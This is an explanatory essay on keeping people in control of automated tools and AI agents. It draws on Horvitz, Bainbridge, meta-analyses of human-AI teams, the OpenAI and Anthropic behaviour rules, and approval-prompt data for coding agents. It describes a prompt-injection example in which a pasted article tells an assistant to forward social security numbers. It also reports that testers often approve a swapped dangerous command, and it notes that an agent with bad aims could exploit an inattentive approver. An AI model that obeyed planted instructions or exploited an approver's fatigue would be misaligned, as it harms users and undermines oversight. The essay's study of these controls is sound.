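| Partial acceptance | Keep the good parts and drop the rest | The parts depend on each other |
| Undo | Reverse what the tool did | Somebody has already relied on it |
| Stated scope | Limit in advance what the tool may do | The limits are vague or nothing enforces them |
| Activity log | Find out later what happened and why | Nobody reads it |
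| Stop | Halt work that is under way | Stopping leaves a job half done |

Undo can lower the threshold for acting, but how much depends on how often the user notices mistakes. Suppose Dana's program holds each acceptance for an hour before sending it, so that she can cancel it. If she always spots the mistakes, she loses perhaps 50 points instead of 400 on an unwanted acceptance, and the threshold falls from 0.97 to about 0.90. If she spots only half of them, the average loss is 225 points and the threshold is still 0.95.

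This is why Shneiderman's design principles include feedback on each user action, progress indicators and completion reports as well as reversible actions. A dishwasher has some of these features, and its owner can also stop it to add another plate. He illustrates the value of logs with flash crashes, in which trading algorithms have lost billions of dollars within minutes. Market managers can often repair the damage if they have adequate records of the trades. A log therefore helps most when someone has the authority to reverse what it records, which an exchange has but Dana doesn't.

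Shneiderman credits Horvitz's work with helping to prepare the way for Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi and colleagues, 2019), which Horvitz co-wrote. The eighteen guidelines cover first use, ordinary use, what happens when the system is wrong, and changes over time. Several repeat the 1999 principles, such as making the service easy to dismiss and doing less when the user's goal is unclear. The last group adds that designers should tell users when the system's abilities change, and should update it cautiously. This matters for any tool that learns, because a user's sense of when to trust it may otherwise be out of date.

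Guidelines like these let a reviewer check whether a product has a feature, but not whether the feature helps users, and research on that is limited. *From Explainable to Interactive AI* (Raees, Meijerink and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of how people interact with AI systems and found that most research helps people understand the system's decisions, or at times contest them. Only a handful of studies let users change how the system works. Recent studies of active interaction mostly looked at low-risk areas such as education, leisure and sports, and much of the literature proposes theory without testing it.

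### Completing, translating and cleaning

A wrong guess does little harm in text completion. Many editors show the suggested words in grey ahead of the cursor and add them to the document only if the writer presses a key to accept them. She can dismiss the suggestion by typing on, and in some editors she can accept it one word at a time. Each suggestion still distracts her briefly, but in Horvitz's terms it is a question she can ignore, so it makes sense to show suggestions even when the probability that they are right is fairly low.

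Whole paragraphs suggested by a writing tool take more effort to check than shorter suggestions, and a key that accepts a whole paragraph at once encourages the writer to skip the checking. Letting the writer accept one sentence at a time would help a little, as long as the sentences make sense separately.

Translation software can write a complete draft for the translator to correct, or it can suggest the next few words and revise the rest of the sentence as she types. In *Agency plus automation* (2019), the computer scientist Jeffrey Heer describes a system of the second kind, along with tools for cleaning and exploring data. He wants people and software to work on a shared representation of the task, such as a half-finished sentence, that both can change. When Heer and his colleagues tested both methods with professional translators, correcting a complete draft was faster, but the interactive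 method produced better translations. A translator might sensibly choose the draft for a manual and the interactive system for poems.

Heer's data-cleaning tool lets users preview suggested changes before choosing one. If an analyst highlights one postcode in a column of addresses, the software proposes several ways to extract all the postcodes into a new column and shows what each would do to the table. She picks one and can adjust it. The steps form a script that she can read, change and run again, so it also serves as a log.

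In another test of the tool, Heer's group had the software suggest changes before the analysts had highlighted anything. The suggestions were often useful, but the analysts did not always value them. They wanted to look at the data first and decide what was wrong with it before getting help. An expected-value calculation based only on whether a suggestion was correct would not have accounted for this preference.

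### Rules for the model itself

LookOut's designers could set a threshold directly. In an assistant built on a large language model, much of the decision to act or ask depends on the model's training, and product settings control only part of it. Developers now publish descriptions of the behaviour they are training for, and some of these cover the same questions as Horvitz's thresholds.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added two rules for agents to its Model Spec in September 2025. One requires a model to act within an agreed scope, and the other requires it to control and disclose side effects. The notes on later editions, up to August 2026, list no change to either rule. Both rules are at "root" level, the highest authority OpenAI gives to instructions, so neither users nor companies that build on the model can switch them off.

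OpenAI defines a scope as the sub-goals a model may pursue, the side effects the user accepts, such as money spent or data used, and the points at which the model must stop and ask. A product can set the scope through its design, for example with an option that lets a coding assistant change files directly. The assistant can also propose one. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March, with a hotel near Canary Wharf and everything booked through a saved account. Before booking anything, the assistant asks the user to confirm non-stop flights if possible, three nights, local transport, a total budget of $4,000, and a 24-hour deadline for completing all bookings.

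Asking that one question instead of four or five is a good way to avoid repeated interruptions. But the user never mentioned a budget, and the assistant suggested the $4,000 itself. People agree more easily when a question comes with a suggested answer, so a busy user may accept the figure without wondering whether she would have chosen less.

Once the user has agreed to a scope, the model must keep to it, even when a step outside it seems to be in her interest. If it can't finish the job within the scope, it must tell her and ask for a wider one. Every scope needs a time limit, after which the model stops until somebody confirms a new one. Any agent the model delegates work to must keep to the same scope and obey the same requests to stop.

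OpenAI wants the model to prefer steps that are easy to reverse, especially those it can reverse without the user's help. Before an irreversible step, it should consider making a backup or doing a trial run. For example, a user asks an assistant to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and delete old promotional emails. The assistant offers to show her the list of newsletters first, and to archive the old emails so that she can recover them. Mistakes then do less harm, so the assistant needs less certainty to go ahead.

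OpenAI also wants the model to check with the user before any step with serious consequences if she may have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not", or if an instruction may have come from someone else. In one of its examples, a user pastes an article and asks for an email summary. The article ends with an instruction to search her mailbox for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The assistant should write the summary, point out the suspicious instruction and send nothing unless she asks again.

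For ordinary ambiguity, OpenAI tells the model to assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, so that it doesn't ask trivial questions. This works well for common preferences, such as a non-stop flight, but less well for people with unusual wishes. An assistant that assumes average tastes has no reason to ask the tourist whether she wants the slow road along the coast.

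### Leaving the choice to the user

Some decisions belong to the user, no matter how confident the model is. OpenAI compares the model to a conscientious employee, who may politely object when a request seems to go against the user's interests but should respect the user's final decision. The model may help someone think through a quarrel with a colleague, but it must never write to the colleague on its own initiative. If a user asks for a tobacco company's business plan, it should write one without first demanding an ethical justification. It would presumably also book the ride to the casino for the gambler in Kozlovski's example, perhaps after mentioning the college fund.

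OpenAI also forbids its model to pursue revenue for OpenAI, avoid being shut down, or appoint itself an enforcer of law or morality. Under the revenue rule, the model should tell a user who is short of money and needs only quick coding hints that the free plan may be enough. This rule addresses the worry that the maker of Dana's email program might tune it to recommend the maker's own services, but it covers only the maker of the model. A company that builds a product on the model may tell it not to mention competitors.

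When a company builds a product on an AI model, its instructions generally take priority over the user's. If it has set the model up as an algebra tutor that gives only hints, a student who asks for the full solution should get another hint. Most parents would approve, but it means that the model helps the user within limits that someone else chose and the user may not see. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude, reasoning that those who restrict their customers too much will lose them to competitors. That is plausible for a recipe app, but it gives little protection to someone whose employer or landlord chose the software.

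Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, covers much of the same ground but relies more on Claude's judgement. It sets a few fixed prohibitions and otherwise mostly explains Anthropic's reasons and asks Claude to behave as a highly ethical and competent professional would. That includes staying within what people have asked for and authorised, and flagging a plan that seems mistaken while respecting the other person's decision. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is poor, Claude may object but should then fix it her way.

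Anthropic also worries about time lost to waiting, so on long tasks Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as asking a person a question and continuing with other work in the meantime, or making choices that are clear and reversible. Claude should be especially careful with potentially destructive steps, and Anthropic thinks a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before one. This is very close to Horvitz's result that the threshold for acting depends on how bad a mistake would be.

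The two companies differ most in how much they prescribe. Suppose the London trip comes to $4,020. OpenAI's rule requires the assistant to check with the traveller even if her answer is obvious. Anthropic's approach might well lead Claude to ask too, since she set a limit, but it leaves more to Claude's judgement, such as whether a hotel slightly outside Canary Wharf is still what she asked for. Anthropic also protects users more firmly when companies build on its model. Those companies may restrict what Claude does but may not use it against the users it is talking to, and Claude should always tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere.

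In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI argues that explicit rules let outsiders tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or intended, and that a more intelligent model would still not know which trade-offs people want it to make. This seems right for an assistant's scope, because users can only plan around limits they can predict. But no list of rules covers every case, and a model that follows the wording of its scope may ask a pointless question about $20 while doing something harmful that nobody thought to exclude. OpenAI partly accepts this. It expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on general dispositions, such as avoiding bad surprises, and it treats its guidance on side effects as considerations to weigh against finishing the job quickly and well.

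### How well do models follow the rules?

OpenAI presents the Model Spec as a target, usually no more than three months ahead of what its models do, and gives several reasons why the models fall short of it. Training may lag behind a new edition or accidentally teach something that conflicts with the Spec, and no training covers every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation, like the wolf classifier.

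In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, published by OpenAI, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six of the company's models on 596 short conversations, each written to check one clause of the Model Spec. An automated grader scored each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median score was 6 or 7.

| Model | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
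| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models did better than GPT-4o, but the improvement did not continue after GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the answers and may have given higher scores to those like its own. Researchers checked the grading instructions against sample answers that people had labelled, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test gives every clause the same weight however important or common the situation is.

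These percentages are almost no help in judging how a model handles scope and irreversible steps. The test consists of simple, everyday text conversations and leaves out agentic tasks, which OpenAI measures with separate internal tests. One published example checks whether a model writes only one haiku when told to, which is poor evidence of whether it will stop at a spending limit.

Even a high score would need to be interpreted in light of the task's length. If a model stayed within its scope in 99 percent of the steps where it could exceed it, and the steps were independent, a task with 100 such steps would still have about a 63 percent chance of at least one breach. Independence is a simplification, since a model that misunderstands its scope will probably exceed it repeatedly, but a low failure rate per step isn't enough for long tasks.

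Software outside the model can enforce some of the limits a user sets. OpenAI recommends recording each scope in a structured form, with entries for the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time, so that the platform can check and enforce it. For example, a booking system can refuse any payment above a traveller's $4,000 limit, even if the model ignores that limit. This works for money, time and access to files, which a program can count or block. Software can't enforce a wish like Dana's to put friends before fees, so she still depends on the model to understand her and to ask when it isn't sure.

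## What do people gain and lose when a tool takes over part of the work?

If Dana's email program answers the easy messages and asks her about the rest, she saves hours every week. But she is left with only the awkward messages, and she may not remember what she has promised a client because she no longer handles the easy ones. Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in process plants and aircraft, where a wrong decision can kill people. *Ironies of Automation* argues that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts.

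### Watching and taking over

Designers who think of operators as unreliable try to remove them from the system. Bainbridge points out that designers make mistakes too, and that they still leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator's job is then usually to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. An expert who has spent years watching automatic controls may have become a beginner again, and has to step in when something has probably gone wrong with the plant. The expert also lacks a feel for the plant's current state. Operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes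 before their shift to get that feel, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that much time.

Watching an automated system is also hard. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a boiler slowly loses power, the thermostat runs it for longer and the room stays at 20 degrees until a night so cold that the boiler can't keep up.

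Bainbridge saw a more serious problem when a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check it. The computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and faster, so he can't follow its decisions as it makes them. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which takes the same judgement the company thought inadequate.

In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she also wanted operators to learn general strategies for solving problems. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

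### How much worse is the fallback?

Sadeghian and Hassenzahl support their criticism of Shneiderman with a 2014 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 18 earlier experiments. Several were on air traffic control, uncrewed aircraft or industrial processes, and each of the 18 compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more at one of the four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) or if it also took over a later stage.

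For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and the result. It is close to +1 if the result rises with every step up in automation, close to −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if there is no consistent link. The averages were as follows:

| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
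| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what was going on | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally improved routine work but made people worse at coping when the automation failed. It also seemed to make the work feel lighter, though that result just missed statistical significance.

The loss grew most where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, as when a tool replaces "Smyth" with "Smith" instead of only underlining it. In the six experiments that covered this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. One explanation is that people who choose their own actions stay aware of the situation, and so are readier to take over. But only two of the six appear to have tested people after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is weak evidence of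 how large the effect is.

The meta-analysis also drew mostly on student participants, and its rank correlations show the direction of a change but not whether people became slightly worse or dangerously worse. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to David Kaber, the critic of SAE's level 3, doubt that such findings can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, because such systems behave in essentially unpredictable ways. They would rather build knowledge by observing these systems. Their doubt applies more to precise predictions than to the general pattern, which Bainbridge had expected from what she knew of real plants.

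The researchers concluded that no middle level of automation gives the benefits without any of the risk. That risk matters for pilots because they may have to take over, but it doesn't matter for elevator passengers.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Part of the loss comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, and commission errors, where a person follows wrong advice. If Dana's program marks messages that contain deadlines, she makes an omission error when she overlooks a deadline it failed to mark. If it reads "3 May" as 5 March and she plans her week around that date, she makes a commission error.

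People can also trust a machine too little. In a survey of 183 clinical psychologists, only 31 percent used algorithms to make predictions about patients, although evidence-based formulas usually predict better than people do. Dana can trust the program too much or too little, and a design that corrects one mistake may encourage the other. Warning her that the program sometimes misreads dates should make her check more, but it may lead her to ignore dates the program read correctly.

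### Are two heads better than one?

To find out whether people and AI do better together, researchers also have to test each alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that did this, published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI scored higher than people alone, with a Hedges' *g* of 0.64. Hedges' *g* is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 percent of people without it.

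But the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). The effect was −0.27 in tasks where people chose between fixed options and 0.19 in tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain in creative tasks came from only 34 of the 370 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

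These experiments mostly tested older kinds of AI, such as classifiers. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the analysis found no overall gain or loss when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that the problem was disappearing. The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), then repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text and makes pictures. Their paper, *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers up to October 2026, almost none of which were in the earlier collection.

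| | Published 2020 to mid-2023, mostly older AI | Generative AI, to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 106 | 451, of which 54 also tested the AI alone |
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

So generative AI still helps people, but the two together still don't beat whichever is better alone. The newer result needs some caution because AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent disagreed with 17 percent of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, mostly because it couldn't open the paper. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the loss from −0.35 to −0.20. The collection contains only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the experiments probably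 used outdated models.

Comparing people and AI together with the better of the two alone also puts the combination at a disadvantage. The better performer is picked after the results are known, while an employer has to choose beforehand. When the two are about equally good, chance helps decide which one scores higher in a small experiment, so the higher score slightly overstates how good that performer is. This probably matters most for creative tasks, where people and generative AI performed about equally well alone. The 2026 paper gives no separate figure for this comparison on creative tasks, so the possible gain from 2024 remains unconfirmed.

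### Knowing when to disagree

In the 2024 analysis, the best predictor of whether the combination would work was whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, adding the AI improved performance by 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, adding people reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

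Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and equally accurate software for different tasks. In one task, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The software was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the software 69 percent. In another, people identified birds in photographs. The software was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent of the time, and people with the software 90 percent.

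We can estimate how well participants settled disagreements with the software by assuming that their mistakes were independent of the software's and that they kept any answer both had got right. For the hotel reviews, exactly one of the two would have been right in about 48 percent of cases. To reach 69 percent accuracy overall, participants must have chosen the right answer in about 60 percent of those cases. If they had always sided with the software, they would have been right in 69 percent of them. For the birds, exactly one was right in about 36 percent of cases, and participants chose the right answer in about 86 percent of those.

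Having the final say therefore helped people who knew about birds and hurt people who couldn't recognise a fake review. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software, which fits these figures. Their explanation also implies that people who most need the software's help benefit least from having the final say.

People may be able to learn this judgement. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most overlooked features that help participants learn, such as feedback on whether their answers were right. The human–AI combination did somewhat better in experiments that gave this feedback, though the evidence is tentative. Feedback is also scarce in many real jobs. The recruiter who sees five of five hundred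 applications never finds out how the other candidates would have done, so she can't learn when to distrust her software.

### A small say in the forecast

People often stop using a forecasting algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes, even if they know it is more accurate than they are. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether letting people change the forecasts would help. In the first study, 288 people with an average age of 22 came to a university laboratory and estimated how 20 real high school students had ranked on a mathematics test. They worked from nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could also use a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, which would have earned them $2.

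One group of participants had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and not using them at all. A second group could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles if they chose the model, and a third could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts completely. A fourth group saw the forecasts and could use them as much or as little as they liked.

Participants were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could change its forecasts, which made their own forecasts more accurate. Because the changes were limited, even someone who moved every forecast 10 percentiles in the wrong direction would be off by no more than 27.5 percentiles on average. In the second study, the amount of adjustment allowed made surprisingly little difference to people's choices. In the third, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied and more willing to use an algorithm again. After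 feedback in that study, people with limited adjustments did better than people with unlimited ones.

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily more control. The results may also mean that people wanted to feel in control. Their adjustments changed the forecast and the payment, but the feeling hardly depended on how much they could adjust. People who could make adjustments also had a higher opinion of the model's performance than those who couldn't, though being able to adjust a model is no evidence that it is accurate.

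The feeling did no harm here, because the model was better than the participants and nobody's future depended on the forecasts. But suppose Herbert's biased hiring software gives April a score of 30, she needs 60 to get an interview, and Herbert can change any score by up to 10 points. Being able to adjust scores may make him feel more comfortable with the software and more responsible for its decisions, but he still can't get her an interview. Small adjustments give users control only if they can change the result in the cases users care about, and a company could easily offer adjustments that never do.

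The experiments are also weak evidence about experienced professionals, because the participants were mostly young people doing a short, unfamiliar task for a few dollars. A doctor or a loan officer might care much more about the size of the adjustment.

### What happens to skill?

Some evidence from medicine supports Bainbridge's warning about fading skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

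Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* describes a study at four centres in Poland that introduced AI in late 2021 and then randomly chose which examinations used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction, all by the same 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after it. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second group.

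The drop was 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), according to HMP Global Learning Network. A separate analysis that adjusted for patients' age and sex also linked the AI to lower detection. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News, in an article on The Hospitalist's website, that they had expected at most a small effect but saw the drop in several centres and among most of the doctors.

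This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes that winter, such as in the mix of patients or the doctors' workload, could explain some of the difference. The study covers only about half a year and included only experienced doctors. Scimex notes that the effect might be larger or smaller for less experienced ones. Omer Ahmad of University College London, who did not take part in the study, called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

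"Deskilling" may not be quite the right word, though. A few months seems short for doctors with thousands of examinations behind them to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may have started to look less carefully because they were used to the computer pointing out suspicious spots. The paper refers to a "change in behavior". If attention was the problem, a reminder might restore it fairly quickly, but if the doctors had lost some skill, they would need retraining.

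The result also raises doubts about Bainbridge's remedy of regular hands-on work. These doctors' detection rate fell although they still did an average of about 34 examinations each without AI after its introduction. Perhaps they needed more practice, or practice with feedback, since a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out that day.

Whether patients are worse off overall depends on how many more adenomas doctors find with the AI on and how often it is off. If a hospital always keeps it on, the lost skill matters little unless the AI breaks down, a doctor moves to a hospital without it, or the AI misses something the doctor would once have spotted.

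### Whose work is it?

People may also lose the sense that the work is theirs. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl list exercising skills, recognition and autonomy among the things that make work meaningful, and they expect people to feel less competent when it isn't clear whether a result came from them or from the machine. This is plausible, but their paper is an argument and doesn't measure authorship. The study of adaptive cruise control they cite comes closest to measuring it, but driving doesn't produce work that people claim as their own.

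Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She took this to show how much skill matters to people. Without it, an operator has a boring job with a lot of responsibility, and loses status. In a preliminary study that she summarises, operators reported a greater feeling of achievement when they could control the process well and had varied activities. The study found only correlations, so operators who already felt good about their work may have rated their controls more highly.

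In the same study, operators reported less stress and better health when the process was easy to control, whether by hand or through adequate automatic equipment. This fits Shneiderman's view that automation and control can go together. It also suggests that people can feel they have achieved something without doing everything by hand.

How much this matters to Dana probably depends on the job, as it did for the building manager with his parking notice. If she starts from a machine's draft of her friend's poems and accepts its rhythm without thinking, she may end up with a translation that readers like but that she wouldn't call hers. Satisfaction isn't a reliable sign of authorship, since the participants who adjusted the test forecasts were satisfied even though the model produced most of each forecast.

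### When more control makes the results worse

More human control can lead to worse results when the machine is better at the task and the person can't tell when it is wrong, as with the hotel reviews, or when the person has too little time to act. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Shneiderman similarly describes excessive human control as a danger zone.

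One reason to keep a person involved anyway is that they may prevent the worst mistakes, even if more mistakes are made overall. Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 scans and makes 50 mistakes, 5 of them disastrous. A doctor who uses the system and can overrule it makes 70 mistakes, but only 2 are disastrous. If an ordinary mistake does 1 unit of harm and a disastrous one does *k* units, the total harm is 45 + 5*k* for the AI alone and 68 + 2*k* for the doctor with the AI. Involving the doctor therefore reduces total harm if a disastrous mistake is more than about eight times as bad as an ordinary one, as it often is in medicine.

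Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, on the condition that the person reduces rare, serious mistakes. Automation bias makes that doubtful, because people learn to stop checking a machine that is usually right. A hospital that keeps a doctor in the process for this reason should measure how many of these mistakes she catches. If she catches none, she takes the blame without improving the results, and both she and the patients would be better off if she spent her time on something else.

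Giving up control of a task also makes it harder to take back later, because people who never do the task by hand gradually lose the ability to judge the machine. But practicing without the tool can harm others. If AI helps doctors find more adenomas, a patient whose doctor works without it to stay in practice gets a worse examination. Practicing on simulators or recorded examinations would spare the patient and let the doctor find out at once what she had missed.

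Giving people control over one part of a task while AI does another may work better than giving them the final say on everything. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, too few to show a reliable gain. In the 2026 collection, people and AI together had better results in experiments with some division of labour, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways. Dana could divide her work like this by letting her program send the thank-you notes while she decides on prices and deadlines.

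All these comparisons assume a right answer, or at least a score that everyone accepts. There is one for a bird's species or a student's rank on a test, but not for Dana's choice between the dull manual and her friend's poems, so the program's accuracy on other tasks is no reason to let it choose for her.

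## Does approving an AI agent's steps amount to control?

Dana could keep the choice between the manual and the poems by having her program ask before it accepts a job. Many AI agents do this throughout their work by showing approval prompts, which ask the user to permit an action before the agent takes it. This keeps a person involved at every step. Coding agents offer the best evidence of how much control these prompts give, because programmers were the first to use agents in large numbers. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software work makes up nearly half of agents' actions through the company's public interface for developers. Anthropic also makes the coding agent Claude Code and has published several studies of how people supervise it.

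### Where a user can step in

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. They quote one from Anthropic, in which language models direct their own steps and tools, "maintaining control over how they accomplish tasks". On that definition, anyone who uses an agent has already given up some control, though they still choose the goal and have a chance to step in along the way.

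A coding agent consists of a language model and software tools that can, for instance, read a file, change it or run a command. The model reads the user's request and picks a tool. The surrounding software runs the tool and passes the result back to the model, which picks the next step. This repeats until the model finishes, stops to ask something, or receives a new message from the user. In a typical Claude Code session, the user writes about four prompts, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Each prompt sets off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

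Suppose Dana, who can't program, asks such an agent to write a program that checks her invoices and emails a reminder to every client whose payment is late. She can step in at five points.

| Point | What Dana can do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Say what she wants and set limits | She doesn't think of something that matters |
| Plan | Read the proposed steps, change them or send them back | The plan leaves out the harmful detail |
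| Single action | Permit or refuse one command | She can't tell what the command does |
| Interruption | Stop the agent midway and redirect it | She isn't watching |
| Review of the result | Try the program on invoices she knows | The agent has already done the damage |

Dana is probably most useful when reviewing the plan. Suppose it says that the agent will write to everyone whose payment is more than 30 days late. She sees at once that this includes the client whose wife has died, and asks for an exception. Half an hour later, the agent requests permission to run a long command that empties a temporary folder. She would probably approve it even if it emptied the folder with her only copies of the invoices.

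Claude Code has a mode for planning before it edits. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the agent reads files and explores in this mode, but normally can't change the user's code until she approves the plan. She can edit the plan herself or say what to change. When she approves it, she also chooses whether to keep confirming each edit.

Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, distinguish the authority to carry out a task from the authority to divide it into parts, to start new tasks, and to change how people and agents work together. They don't test the scheme, but it helps to describe what an approval prompt leaves out. By the time Dana sees the command, the agent has divided up the work and chosen this step. She can veto it, but like the recruiter with her five applications, she doesn't see the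 alternatives.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe an agent's autonomy by the role left to its user. They think designers can choose this role independently of the agent's capability, since even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step.

| User's role | Who does what | Controls the user needs |
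|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans the work and calls on the agent for help. | Her own planning, and an agent that acts only when she calls on it or approves |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work, often in parallel. | A way to hand work over in either direction, and a shared view of progress |
| Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences. | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
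| Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a step with serious consequences. | Prompts before such steps, and a way to set which steps need one |
| Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read its log. | An emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the roles with a request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. An agent that treats its user as a consultant may ask what she wants from the report, while one that treats her as an approver chooses a casual document with bullet points and asks her to confirm it. She can refuse, and the agent will offer other formats, but like the traveller with the suggested $4,000 budget, she may agree to something she wouldn't have thought of herself.

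They recommend the approver role for work that involves many minor decisions, and they list "meaningless rubber stamping" among its unsolved problems. An agent with bad aims could exploit an approver who has stopped paying attention. They also doubt that an approval step alone makes an agent much safer, because an agent that can earn money without help poses similar risks to one that needs a single click from its user to do so.

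The five roles describe moments of use better than whole products. Dana is a consultant while she discusses the plan, an approver when a prompt appears, and an observer when she goes to lunch. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. The user therefore approves about as often as an operator would, but the agent has done most of the planning that would have helped her understand what she is approving.

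### What people let through

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) gives the most detailed figures on approval prompts and reports that users approved 97 percent of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March, reported 93 percent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, someone who studies each one will also approve 97 percent. Anthropic's comparison with plans is stronger evidence, because users rejected 39 percent of those. Plans come up less often than commands and describe in ordinary language something the user asked for, so users may read them more closely. But people also reject plans to refine them, and a first plan may need changing more often than a routine command, so attention probably explains only part of the gap.

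By June 2026, about half of the people who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that skips permission checks.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused. Anthropic then ran its automated check on the same commands, and it blocked 937, or 89 percent.

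The share of testers who caught the command fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This decline looks like approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop reading them. But fatigue within the session doesn't explain why five out of six testers missed the command early on. Some may not have understood it, and others may already have had the habit of clicking "yes" from their jobs. Showing fewer prompts would help, but probably not enough.

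Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, from which we can work out the rest.

| | Check blocked the command | Check let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

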